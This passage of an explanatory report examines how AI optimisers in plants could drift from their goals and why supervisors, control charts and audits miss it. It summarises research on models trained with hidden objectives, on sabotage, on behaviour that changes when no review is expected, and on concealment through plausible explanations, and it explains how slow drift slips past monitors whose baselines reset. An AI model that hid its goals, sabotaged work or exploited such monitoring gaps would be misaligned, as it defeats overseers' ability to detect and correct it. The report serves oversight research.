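At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the limits on actions. It discarded those predicted to break a limit on results, then usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with the existing rule-based controller. It used 9 per cent less energy than the old controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept within the limits on results about as often.

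The building managers had never had to write such a list of limits before, and it proved hard. They could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the software with no permitted action. Others ruled out things that the old controller did routinely, and the engineers relaxed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted qualities applies to any gap in such a list.

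The engineers kept the slowest decisions away from the optimiser. Rules written by people decided how many chillers should run and, to prevent too-frequent switching, allowed chillers to be turned on or off only once every two hours. The optimiser also did not control the order in which the chillers took turns, which affects how evenly they wear over several weeks. Its time horizon was only 15 minutes. The equivalent on the battery-cell line would be a fixed minimum of upkeep hours that the optimiser could not change.

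Luo and colleagues also found that an early version of their prediction model was useless despite its low average error, because its predictions often did not respond to the settings it was supposed to choose between. The old controller had rarely varied those settings, so the model could predict well from the weather and the demand for cooling alone. The team noticed the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect. They then sometimes accepted a higher average error to get a model that passed this test.

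Two features of the experiment matter for whether drift would be visible. The software retrained every day on the plant's records, the same process that caused the errors in the imaginary wear model on the battery-cell line. It also sometimes tried settings whose effects were less certain, so the records did not narrow to cases that fit its existing predictions. Trying uncertain settings works for water temperatures, but few owners would let machines break to keep a wear model accurate.

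Alternating daily between the two controllers also allowed the learning controller to be compared with one that does not learn, a comparison most plants lack. This would reveal a sudden change in behaviour well, but it would be much worse at revealing slow damage, because both controllers used the same chillers and any extra wear caused by one would also affect the other's results.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not treat Google's cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning makes little difference here, because proxy gaming does not depend on the optimisation method.

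### A distillation column in Japan

The longest record from a production plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the AI controller, announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after a trial of almost a year, in which it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

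Engineers set the objective through the reward function, the formula that scores the system's results. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes the two companies' precautions. They trained the model on a simulator built from plant data, and if its behaviour was hard to explain, they trained it further. For six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. When the model took control of the valves, it had to stay within fixed rules, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and the operators could stop it.

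By 2026 the system had been in routine service for more than four years, with no problems attributed to the model. This information comes from the supplier and its customer, who both benefit if the system is seen as a success. But four years is long enough for a badly chosen objective to have caused problems, and the plant would have struggled to hide out-of-specification product from its own customers.

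The column is also an easy case because instruments measure the liquid level, the steam and the quality of the product, which together cover nearly all of what the owners want from those two valves. Yokogawa adds that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. An unchanged model cannot drift through retraining, but the plant can change until the model's old objective no longer suits it.

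### Siemens and software that configures a whole plant

Siemens' *Toward Autonomous Software* (2026) describes "self-evolving software" that the company is developing. It should halve the time needed to fit a large plant with a manufacturing execution system, the software that manages production at level 3 of the ISA-95 scheme, which typically takes months. A plant operator would state a target, such as maximum energy efficiency, and AI agents would adjust parameters throughout the plant to meet it, down to the controllers on individual machines.

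People would still choose the target, which could also be productivity, speed, service life or a combination. The limits are less settled, and the head of the programme says that teaching the agents what they must not do is a central focus of the research. In June 2026 the team was still testing the software on virtual plants, where about nine in ten attempts succeeded.

A failed attempt on a virtual plant can teach something without harming a real one. The nine successful attempts also deserve attention, because their value depends on how success is defined. If the test is whether the plant reaches its energy target, a configuration that saves energy by postponing maintenance would pass, and the agents could apply it to every machine at once.

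| System | What it tries to improve | What people protect separately | Does it keep learning in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre cooling | Energy use | Safe operating conditions | Yes, from new plant data |
| Cooling in two buildings | Energy use | Comfort, safety, frequency of switching | Yes, retrained daily |
| ENEOS distillation column | Steady level, use of waste heat, product quality | Fixed limits, alarms, automatic shutdowns | No retraining reported |
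| Siemens' self-evolving software | A target chosen by the plant operator | Boundaries still under research | Still in tests |

None of these four systems meets the full Paderborn definition, because people set the objectives of all of them. The three that have run real equipment took over quick, repetitive decisions near the machines, while people kept the slower decisions about what the plant is for. The record so far gives little support to the premise that owners are handing over the power to adjust objectives, and more to the premise that people withdraw from approving individual decisions, at least where approval is dull and the results are easy to measure.

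### Petrol prices nobody agreed on

The best-documented case of learning systems producing a result that nobody specified comes from petrol stations, not factories. Software that sets prices with machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017. It uses costs, sales and rivals' prices to choose prices aimed at increasing profit, then learns from the sales that follow. Its developers say most users let it run without human intervention. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the stations' margins changed, meaning the gap between what drivers pay and what the fuel costs the station.

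No public list shows which stations use the software, and Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how their team inferred it. German law makes petrol prices public, so the team could look for abrupt changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to the weather. The team classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

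Adopters might have earned more anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To account for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each of its stations would, reasoning that head offices often help pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, the increase would be 1.2 cents, which few drivers would notice.

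Assad and colleagues report that stations with no local competitor gained nothing from the software. If the benefit had come only from better demand forecasting, these stations should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimate that rise at almost 40 per cent, compared with markets where none had.

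They also found a likely mechanism. In markets where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 each. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 1,600 litres, earning €128 a day. Once its rival matches the cut, both sell 1,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earn €80. If the rival takes a week to match, the first station earns an extra €196 before its profit falls. If the rival takes an hour, the first station earns little more than €1 extra. Software could learn from experience that price cuts reduce profit, even if it has no concept of a cartel.

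The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the team inferred adoption rather than observing it. If the brands that promoted the software changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time, the estimate would include the effects of those changes. An earlier draft by Assad and the same co-authors found a smaller effect in the same direction, 9 per cent on average and 28 per cent where both of two stations adopted the software. No one outside the trade knows whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms, and that, in theory, pricing algorithms can make markets more or less competitive.

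The software pursued profit, as its owners wanted, so this is not strictly goal drift, even though drivers lost out. It is closer to the production web, and to Kulveit and colleagues' warning about industries in which every system does what its owner wants. An inspector who examined one station would have found software working as intended. Economists detected the effect only by comparing thousands of stations, which they could do only because the law had made the prices public.

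### No reported case of a plant rewriting its own objective

None of these accounts describes a plant that changed its own written objective, because in each case people fixed the objective and the software had no authority to alter it. Four years of steady operation at Yokkaichi are evidence about a well-designed fixed objective, but they cannot show what an optimiser would do if it could adjust the weights in its objective.

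Proxy gaming and behavioural drift were possible in some of these systems, and the accounts report no harm from either. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such cases are to become public. For example, someone might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a plant has drifted. If 90 per cent of such cases became public, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2 per cent. If only 5 per cent became public, hearing nothing would lower it only to 0.19 / 0.99, or about 19 per cent.

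For factories, the true figure is probably closer to the low end. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that build or use them, and these companies mainly publish savings in energy or steam, which the software was set up to achieve. A plant that had sacrificed something else could publish the same results. Its owners might not know, since supervisors tend to watch a system less closely after it has worked well for a long time. If a roller failed early, the maintenance records would show a worn roller, and nobody would have reason to connect it with an optimiser's decisions two years before. Even deliberate misconduct can stay hidden in products that officials test, as it did for years in diesel cars whose software reduced emissions properly only during the test.

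The petrol study suggests what stronger evidence would require. The economists had prices from before and after the software arrived, from stations with and without it, and they did not depend on the software's suppliers for the data. To check factories for neglected upkeep in the same way, researchers would need records of machine-hours, repairs and breakdowns from many plants over many years, and companies generally keep such records confidential.

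## Why supervisors and monitoring can miss a slow change of goal

Supervisors and monitoring software can both miss a goal that changes slowly enough. Plant staff are better placed than outside researchers to notice the drift, because they can see records that the researchers cannot. On the battery-cell line, a supervisor could check the hours of upkeep at any time, and software could track them continuously. But people pay less attention to a machine that keeps working well, and monitoring software often compares today's readings with a baseline that has shifted along with the process.

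### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem with human supervisors comes from process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators get the rarest and hardest cases, and must watch the machine in between.

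Meanwhile, the operators' skill at controlling the process fades. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like the beginner, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge added that manual operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone answering a sudden alarm has no time to do.

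Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working.

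Another irony, and the one that matters most for goal drift, is that owners install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. On the battery-cell line, a schedule with two minutes less upkeep than last week's would look acceptable.

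Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on earlier studies, but later experiments support much of it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as machines took over more of a task, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but they became less aware of the situation and less able to take back control. This decline becomes apparent only when the automation fails.

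### Complacency in novices and experts

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two related failures. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and automation bias means following its advice when other evidence points elsewhere. The review found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A supervisor with a single screen and no other duties would be less prone to it, but few companies would pay someone to do only that job.

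Both experts and novices became complacent about automation, and training and instructions did little to prevent it, according to the summary in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI models that write, defend and attack software. Ghanem adds that people became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied. An optimiser that consistently performs well therefore creates the worst conditions for keeping its supervisor vigilant.

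Complacency can begin as a sensible use of a supervisor's time. After 500 checks without a fault, a common rule of thumb suggests that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of decisions are faulty, so the supervisor might well do more good elsewhere. But the rule holds only if the fault rate stays constant, which it does not in a drifting system.

### From approving to reading summaries

Ghanem says people gradually move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and then out of it, where they only get a summary afterwards. This happens partly because the nominal overseer grows complacent and stops really checking, and partly because of the machines' speed, which also takes people out of the loop in the production web.

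Ghanem uses earlier research to argue for this sequence and does not measure it, but data on coding agents show its first stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of a coding agent's requests for permission to run commands. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users automatically approved every request in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent.

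Anthropic published the newer figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. A high approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness when most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, but 3 per cent of individual commands. People seem to think harder about what an agent plans to do than about each step. That is a reason to ask the battery-cell line's owners how machine time should be divided and to leave valve settings to the machine.

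Experienced users may also supervise differently. They interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. This is a reasonable way to supervise from on the loop, but it works much better against a sudden mistake than against a slow change, in which no single day looks unusual.

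Careless approval can even cause drift. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of a feedback loop in which developers train systems on the responses of overseers whose attention has already declined. If the battery-cell line's optimiser learned from which schedules its supervisor accepted, a year of approval without checking would train it to treat shortened maintenance as acceptable.

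By the time people only read summaries, they also depend on the system for their information. Ghanem's model of how errors get past a checker helps explain why this matters. Let b be the chance that the optimiser produces a bad schedule in a given situation, and t the chance that the supervisor misses it. The share of all schedules that are bad and get through is

escape rate = average(b) × average(t) + Cov(b, t)

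The last term, the covariance, is positive when the situations that cause the optimiser to make errors also tend to mislead the supervisor. Suppose that b is 2 per cent and t is 5 per cent in ordinary weeks, and that they are 18 and 35 per cent in equally common difficult weeks. The averages are 10 and 20 per cent, so independent errors would let 2 per cent of schedules through. Because both rates rise in the same weeks, the actual figure is 3.2 per cent. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who reads the machine's assessment before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A supervisor who starts from the optimiser's own summary is likely to miss the same problems the optimiser missed.

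### People supervising AI agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Recent experiments suggest that human checking misses a great deal.

In the largest of these studies, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had no real project at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but that would not easily explain why refusals fell as the sessions went on.

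In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how checking fails. They asked 36 people to get short Python functions from a coding agent and to hand each one over once it had passed some automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the code had a fault that the checks did not catch.

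Participants corrected the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks, but the extra work often could not have exposed the fault. One program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it.

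People corrected 28 per cent of the hidden faults in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had performed. A supervisor on the battery-cell line would get no such feedback until a neglected roller failed, perhaps years later.

A visible failure also made people more alert, but a single correct result afterwards may have undone most of that effect. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

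Both experiments used short tasks with planted faults, which differ from ordinary supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, criticise controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on such artificial checking tasks. The faults were also easier to detect than goal drift, because each was in a single command or function, where a careful enough person could have found it. By contrast, when a drifting system cuts upkeep by two minutes a week, every schedule is nearly the same as one the supervisor has already accepted.

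### How a control chart works

Automated monitoring does not depend on a person staying attentive. Factories have long used a simple statistical tool, the control chart, to detect changes in a process. An engineer first measures the process while it is working properly to find the average reading (the baseline) and the standard deviation, which measures how much readings normally vary. The chart raises an alarm whenever a new reading falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline.

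Suppose the battery-cell line should get three hours of upkeep a day, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The chart records one reading a day and raises an alarm if it is below two hours or above four. If the readings follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, each reading from a steady process has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside these limits by chance. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore 1 / 0.0027, or about 370 readings, which is about a year.

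If the average shifts by d standard deviations, the chance of an alarm at each reading becomes

p = 1 − [Φ(3 − d) − Φ(−3 − d)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The average wait is 1 / p. For a shift of half a standard deviation, p is 0.0064 and the wait is about 155 readings. The chart would take five months, on average, to notice that the line had lost ten minutes of upkeep a day.

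The standard chart is slow because it judges each reading alone. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes its main use as detecting a gradual shift or trend. It keeps a running sum for each direction:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

Here zᵢ is how far reading i lies from the baseline in that direction, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a shift of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 to the sum per reading, so the sum reaches 5 after about ten readings.

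The table compares the two charts. Most of its figures come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a guide by the statistical software maker JMP. The standard chart's figure for a shift of 0.1 comes from the formula above.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Lost upkeep per day | Average readings before an alarm, standard chart | Average readings before an alarm, cumulative-sum chart |
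|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 370 (false alarm) | 465 (false alarm) |
| 0.1 | 2 minutes | 353 | 349 |
| 0.25 | 5 minutes | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 10 minutes | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 44 | 10 |

The cumulative-sum chart detects a ten-minute loss about four times as fast as the standard chart and gives fewer false alarms. Neither chart is much use for detecting a two-minute loss, because each raises an alarm only slightly more often than it would if nothing had changed.

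### A baseline that moves with the process

Now suppose that daily upkeep falls by two minutes, or 0.1 standard deviations, every week, and that the monitoring software resets its baseline each week to the previous week's average. Each week's average is then only 0.1 standard deviations below the baseline. The standard chart raises an alarm about once in 353 days, compared with once in 370 for a line that has not changed. After a year, upkeep has fallen by 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 standard deviations, from 180 minutes a day to 76. The owners have probably seen about one alarm, as they would in a year without drift.

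With the original baseline, the same chart would easily have caught the change. The chance of an alarm would have passed 50 per cent in the eleventh week, when upkeep was 22 minutes short, and reached about 95 per cent by the end of the sixteenth. Resetting the baseline every week makes the drift hard to see because it splits one large change into 52 tiny ones.

A better-tuned chart could partly make up for the reset. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says k should be half the shift the engineer wants to detect, which here means 0.05. With h set to keep false alarms about as rare as before, this chart would need roughly 230 readings to flag a constant gap of 0.1, and by then upkeep would be more than an hour short. The chart would also have to carry its running sum over from week to week. If the reset cleared the sum too, the chart would start again every seven readings and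 almost never raise an alarm.

Engineers have good reasons to adjust baselines. Seasons change, suppliers deliver different materials, and a chart based on last year's conditions raises alarms all the time. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) tested ways of spotting overheating while a motor's normal temperature was changing. When the normal temperature rose, the method that never adjusted its baseline performed poorly, and the others did well. The adjusting baseline left out the most recent four hours of data to avoid treating an overheating fault as normal. That delay suits a fault that develops within hours, but it would not stop the baseline from absorbing a decline in upkeep over a year.

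Updating the baseline that a detector uses for comparison helps some detectors and harms others. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) tested this on industrial control systems, scoring each detector by how reliably it ranked abnormal moments above normal ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.848 with a fixed baseline and 0.709 when it refitted the baseline every hour to a recent 12-hour window. It scored 0.920 when the updating had safeguards. Another detector lost much of its ability to tell normal from abnormal when its baseline was updated. A factory therefore cannot assume that a setting that worked for one detector will work for another.

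People move baselines too. After a process improves, engineers often recalculate the limits so that the chart flags departures from the new level. If the optimiser on the battery-cell line raises output by cutting upkeep, the output chart shows an improvement, and a manager may well make the higher output the new baseline.

### What the chart leaves out

Even an ideal chart shows only what somebody measures, so a system can game a proxy measure without changing the chart. For example, a chart of maintenance hours will show a cut in hours, but not whether the crew or the robots spent them on the right machines.

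Automatic control can also hide a problem in a quantity that the plant measures. Bainbridge wrote that it can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for each change, so nobody sees a trend until it is beyond control. Suppose the pump that feeds the coating paste is wearing out. The controller runs it a little faster each week to keep the coating at the right thickness. The thickness chart shows nothing until the pump reaches its maximum speed, although the trend was visible in the pump's speed all along. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should also watch for unusual movements in the variables and should "fail obviously", because a machine that degrades gracefully is harder to monitor.

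An optimiser that manages a whole plant has many more ways to compensate. It can keep output steady by moving jobs from a worn machine to a healthy one, then to a third. This is good scheduling, but it also delays the drop in output that would make someone investigate.

### Fixed references and independent measurements

Slow drift is still detectable in principle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference, and the weekly reset removes the fixed reference. The owners could store the division of machine time they originally approved and compare every later division with it, while using a second chart with a moving baseline to detect sudden faults. They would update the stored version only when they agreed to a change, such as more energy saving in winter. The cumulative loss of upkeep would then be visible long before the end of the year.

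The monitor can drift too, so it needs a fixed reference as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies systems in which one AI model, the judge, grades another's work. If the grades rise, either the work has improved or the judge has become more lenient. Regularly regrading a fixed set of examples helps to separate the two, because any change in those grades must come from the judge. On the battery-cell line, engineers could keep one worn roller and show it to the inspection camera every month. If the camera's software began to rate that roller as healthy, they would know that the software had changed.

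Independent measurement covers what the charts leave out. A technician who measures roller thickness with a separate gauge does not rely on the optimiser's choice of jobs or its summaries. Even a few such measurements a year could reveal wear that thousands of output readings had missed. However, somebody has to pay for the visit and stop the machine. In a plant that runs without people, that will happen only if the owners require it, for instance at a checkpoint.

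Adding monitors is a poor substitute for choosing good ones. *Who Drifted* found that a common test, repeated after every new observation without correcting for the repetition, gave false alarms in 75 per cent of drift-free runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. A properly calibrated alternative avoided the false alarms but missed a real, subtle change in the judge. Control charts can also produce too many false alarms. A plant with 1,000 standard charts and daily readings would get nearly three a day with nothing wrong, and its supervisors would soon learn to dismiss them.

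## Why a changed goal is hard to find in an audit

An auditor, who is independent of the plant, must establish what goal the system now pursues and whether its owners ever authorised it. This is harder than checking a control chart, which only compares a reading with its baseline.

### What an auditor would need

On the battery-cell line, an auditor would start from the objective the owners authorised, including its weights and limits and a plain statement of what each proxy stands for. Without that document, the auditor could not tell whether a low weight on upkeep was drift or company policy. The auditor would also need a record of every later change to the objective's weights, the training data and the software, with the reason for it and the name of whoever approved it. The reasons matter because the owners may want extra weight on energy saving in January but not in June.

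An auditor could detect objective rewriting from these records. If the owners set the weight on upkeep at 1 and the file now contains 0.6 with no approval, the audit could take just an afternoon. Proxy gaming and behavioural drift don't change the written objective, so the auditor has to look for them by testing what the optimiser does. The safest way is to connect a copy of it to a simulated line, where a bad decision does no damage.

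The optimiser should not keep the audit records. Agarwal, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, propose company data systems in which AI agents do nearly all the work, including generating the audit logs. They also warn that a fault may appear in one layer of the system and have its cause in another. On the battery-cell line, a plan with too little maintenance could result from a weight set in business planning or from a faulty wear model. In either case, an auditor who saw only the planner's log would find that the planner was working correctly.

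Even where the law obliges owners to keep such records, they may not be enough to reveal what the system pursues.

### A goal spread over millions of numbers

The battery-cell line's three weights are stored as three lines in a file. If the optimiser is a neural network that learned its priorities from data, no such lines exist. Its decisions depend on millions or billions of parameters, each of which affects many decisions.

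Researchers have tools for looking inside such networks, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to name. One pattern became active whenever the model did something odd that served the goal, such as recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. In the original model, the same pattern had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who didn't already know the goal could easily have labelled the pattern "chemistry" and not investigated it further.

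Access to the parameters may also help an auditor less than expected. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit programs that predict how stroke patients will fare. One of its tasks was to write a formula that reproduced each program's predictions. For two neural networks, its formulas captured 95.1 per cent of the variation in the predictions when it could see the parameters, and 94.7 per cent when it could only submit imaginary patients and read the results. Across all the programs, the typical formula had 128 terms, so an auditor can run calculations with it but can't understand it at a glance.

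### Different goals, same behaviour

Even a perfect description of what a system does may not reveal its goal. OpenAI gives the example of an image classifier that is meant to detect disease in X-rays but learns to recognise which hospital took them. Its answers look right as long as the sick patients keep coming from the same hospitals.

The same thing could happen on the battery-cell line. Suppose one optimiser maximises √x + √y + √z, as the owners intended, where z is the hours spent on upkeep and x and y are the hours spent on the other two tasks. Another maximises only √x + √y, but a rule requires it to give upkeep at least three hours. With nine hours to divide, both choose (3, 3, 3), so years of schedules would not distinguish them. An auditor could distinguish them by simulating an unusual case with twelve hours, where the first chooses (4, 4, 4) and the second chooses (4.5, 4.5,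 3).

It is hard for an auditor to know which unusual case will reveal a changed goal. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to behave badly only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Under that condition, for example, one model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour without that trigger, and the models showed it no more often than harmless models did.

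Kane and colleagues used light retraining to identify which models already had a suspected behaviour. They trained each model on examples of the behaviour while letting only about 5 per cent of its parameters change, and the models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Retraining 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters produced 64 per cent of the effect of retraining all of them. The light retraining had no effect for two kinds of behaviour that an earlier search had not found in the model. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but still has to suspect the right behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

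### The version that passed

An audit certificate covers the version of the software that the auditor examined. The cooling optimiser in Luo and colleagues' experiment retrained every day, so a two-week audit would have ended fourteen versions later. Owners can freeze the software between audits, but they lose the adaptation they bought it for.

If they let it keep learning, auditors can save effort by looking only at what has changed, provided somebody kept the old version. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this for language models. They run the old and new versions over the same ordinary text and, at each point, compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token v:

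Δ(v) = ℓ_new(v) − ℓ_old(v)

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability. Tokens whose scores keep rising are clues to what the retraining taught. For instance, a model retrained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in passages about something else. When Kocher and colleagues examined a model with planted biases, a single pass turned up words related to only about a third of the biases.

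A numerical scheduler does not use words, but an auditor could still compare two versions of it by giving both the same thousand past situations and listing the decisions that differ. The older version should be the one the owners originally approved. Comparing each version only with last week's would hide slow drift, just as a control chart does when its baseline resets every week.

### Full logs and ready explanations

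Even when everything is recorded, somebody has to find the evidence in the records. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, then scored and summarised them. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but only one of the three saboteurs stood out in its overall reports and average scores, because many milder oddities obscured the evidence. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

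Deliberately hidden sabotage is much harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for a dishonest AI and ran experiments, some of them rigged to reach a false conclusion. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per project, a full log of commands and file changes, and help from AI, and they could rerun anything. Across random pairs of one rigged and one honest project, the auditors were more suspicious of the rigged one 59 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. They fully identified how a project was rigged in 17 per cent of cases. The best AI auditors probably did better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73 and 32 per cent on the same two measures, although it could not run experiments.

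Owners who ask the system to explain itself, instead of doing all this reading, risk getting a plausible answer that hides the real reason for its behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a model to conceal its goal. Before that training, when a user asked why it had added odds to a percentage, the model attributed the habit to flaws in its training. Afterwards, it still had the habit, but it described odds as a way of expressing probabilities that it found helpful. A user who had not seen the first answer would have no reason to doubt the second.

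Pressing a model harder to reveal a hidden goal can make it report one it doesn't have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary model with no hidden goal. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having one, the auditor rarely concluded that the model had none. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor reached the right conclusion only about half the time.

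An explanation is more useful if the auditor treats it as a prediction to test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly evaluates explanations of AI behaviour through experiments that change the situation. If the optimiser on the battery-cell line gives urgent orders as its reason for postponing a roller replacement, the auditor can rerun that day in the simulator without those orders. If the optimiser still postpones the job, the urgent orders were not the reason.

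### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

The most direct way to measure how well audits work is to plant a goal in a system and ask other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. The hidden goal was a form of proxy gaming. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws.

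Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues planted the goal in a model. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films. One supposed bias was to give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so the goal itself favoured concealment. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. In their replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues left five biases out of this further training, but the model came to exploit those more as well, apparently because it had learned the general aim in addition to specific habits.

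Four teams then investigated the original model without knowing its hidden goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Kocher and colleagues note that some teams in such auditing games failed even after tens of hours of researchers' time.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals. The investigator found the goal in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to stick to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many investigators to correct for this raised the rate to 42 per cent. The training-data search and the tools for examining internals were key to the investigators' success, so a factory auditor who can only question the optimiser would be at a serious disadvantage. These rates may be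 somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this task while developing the investigator.

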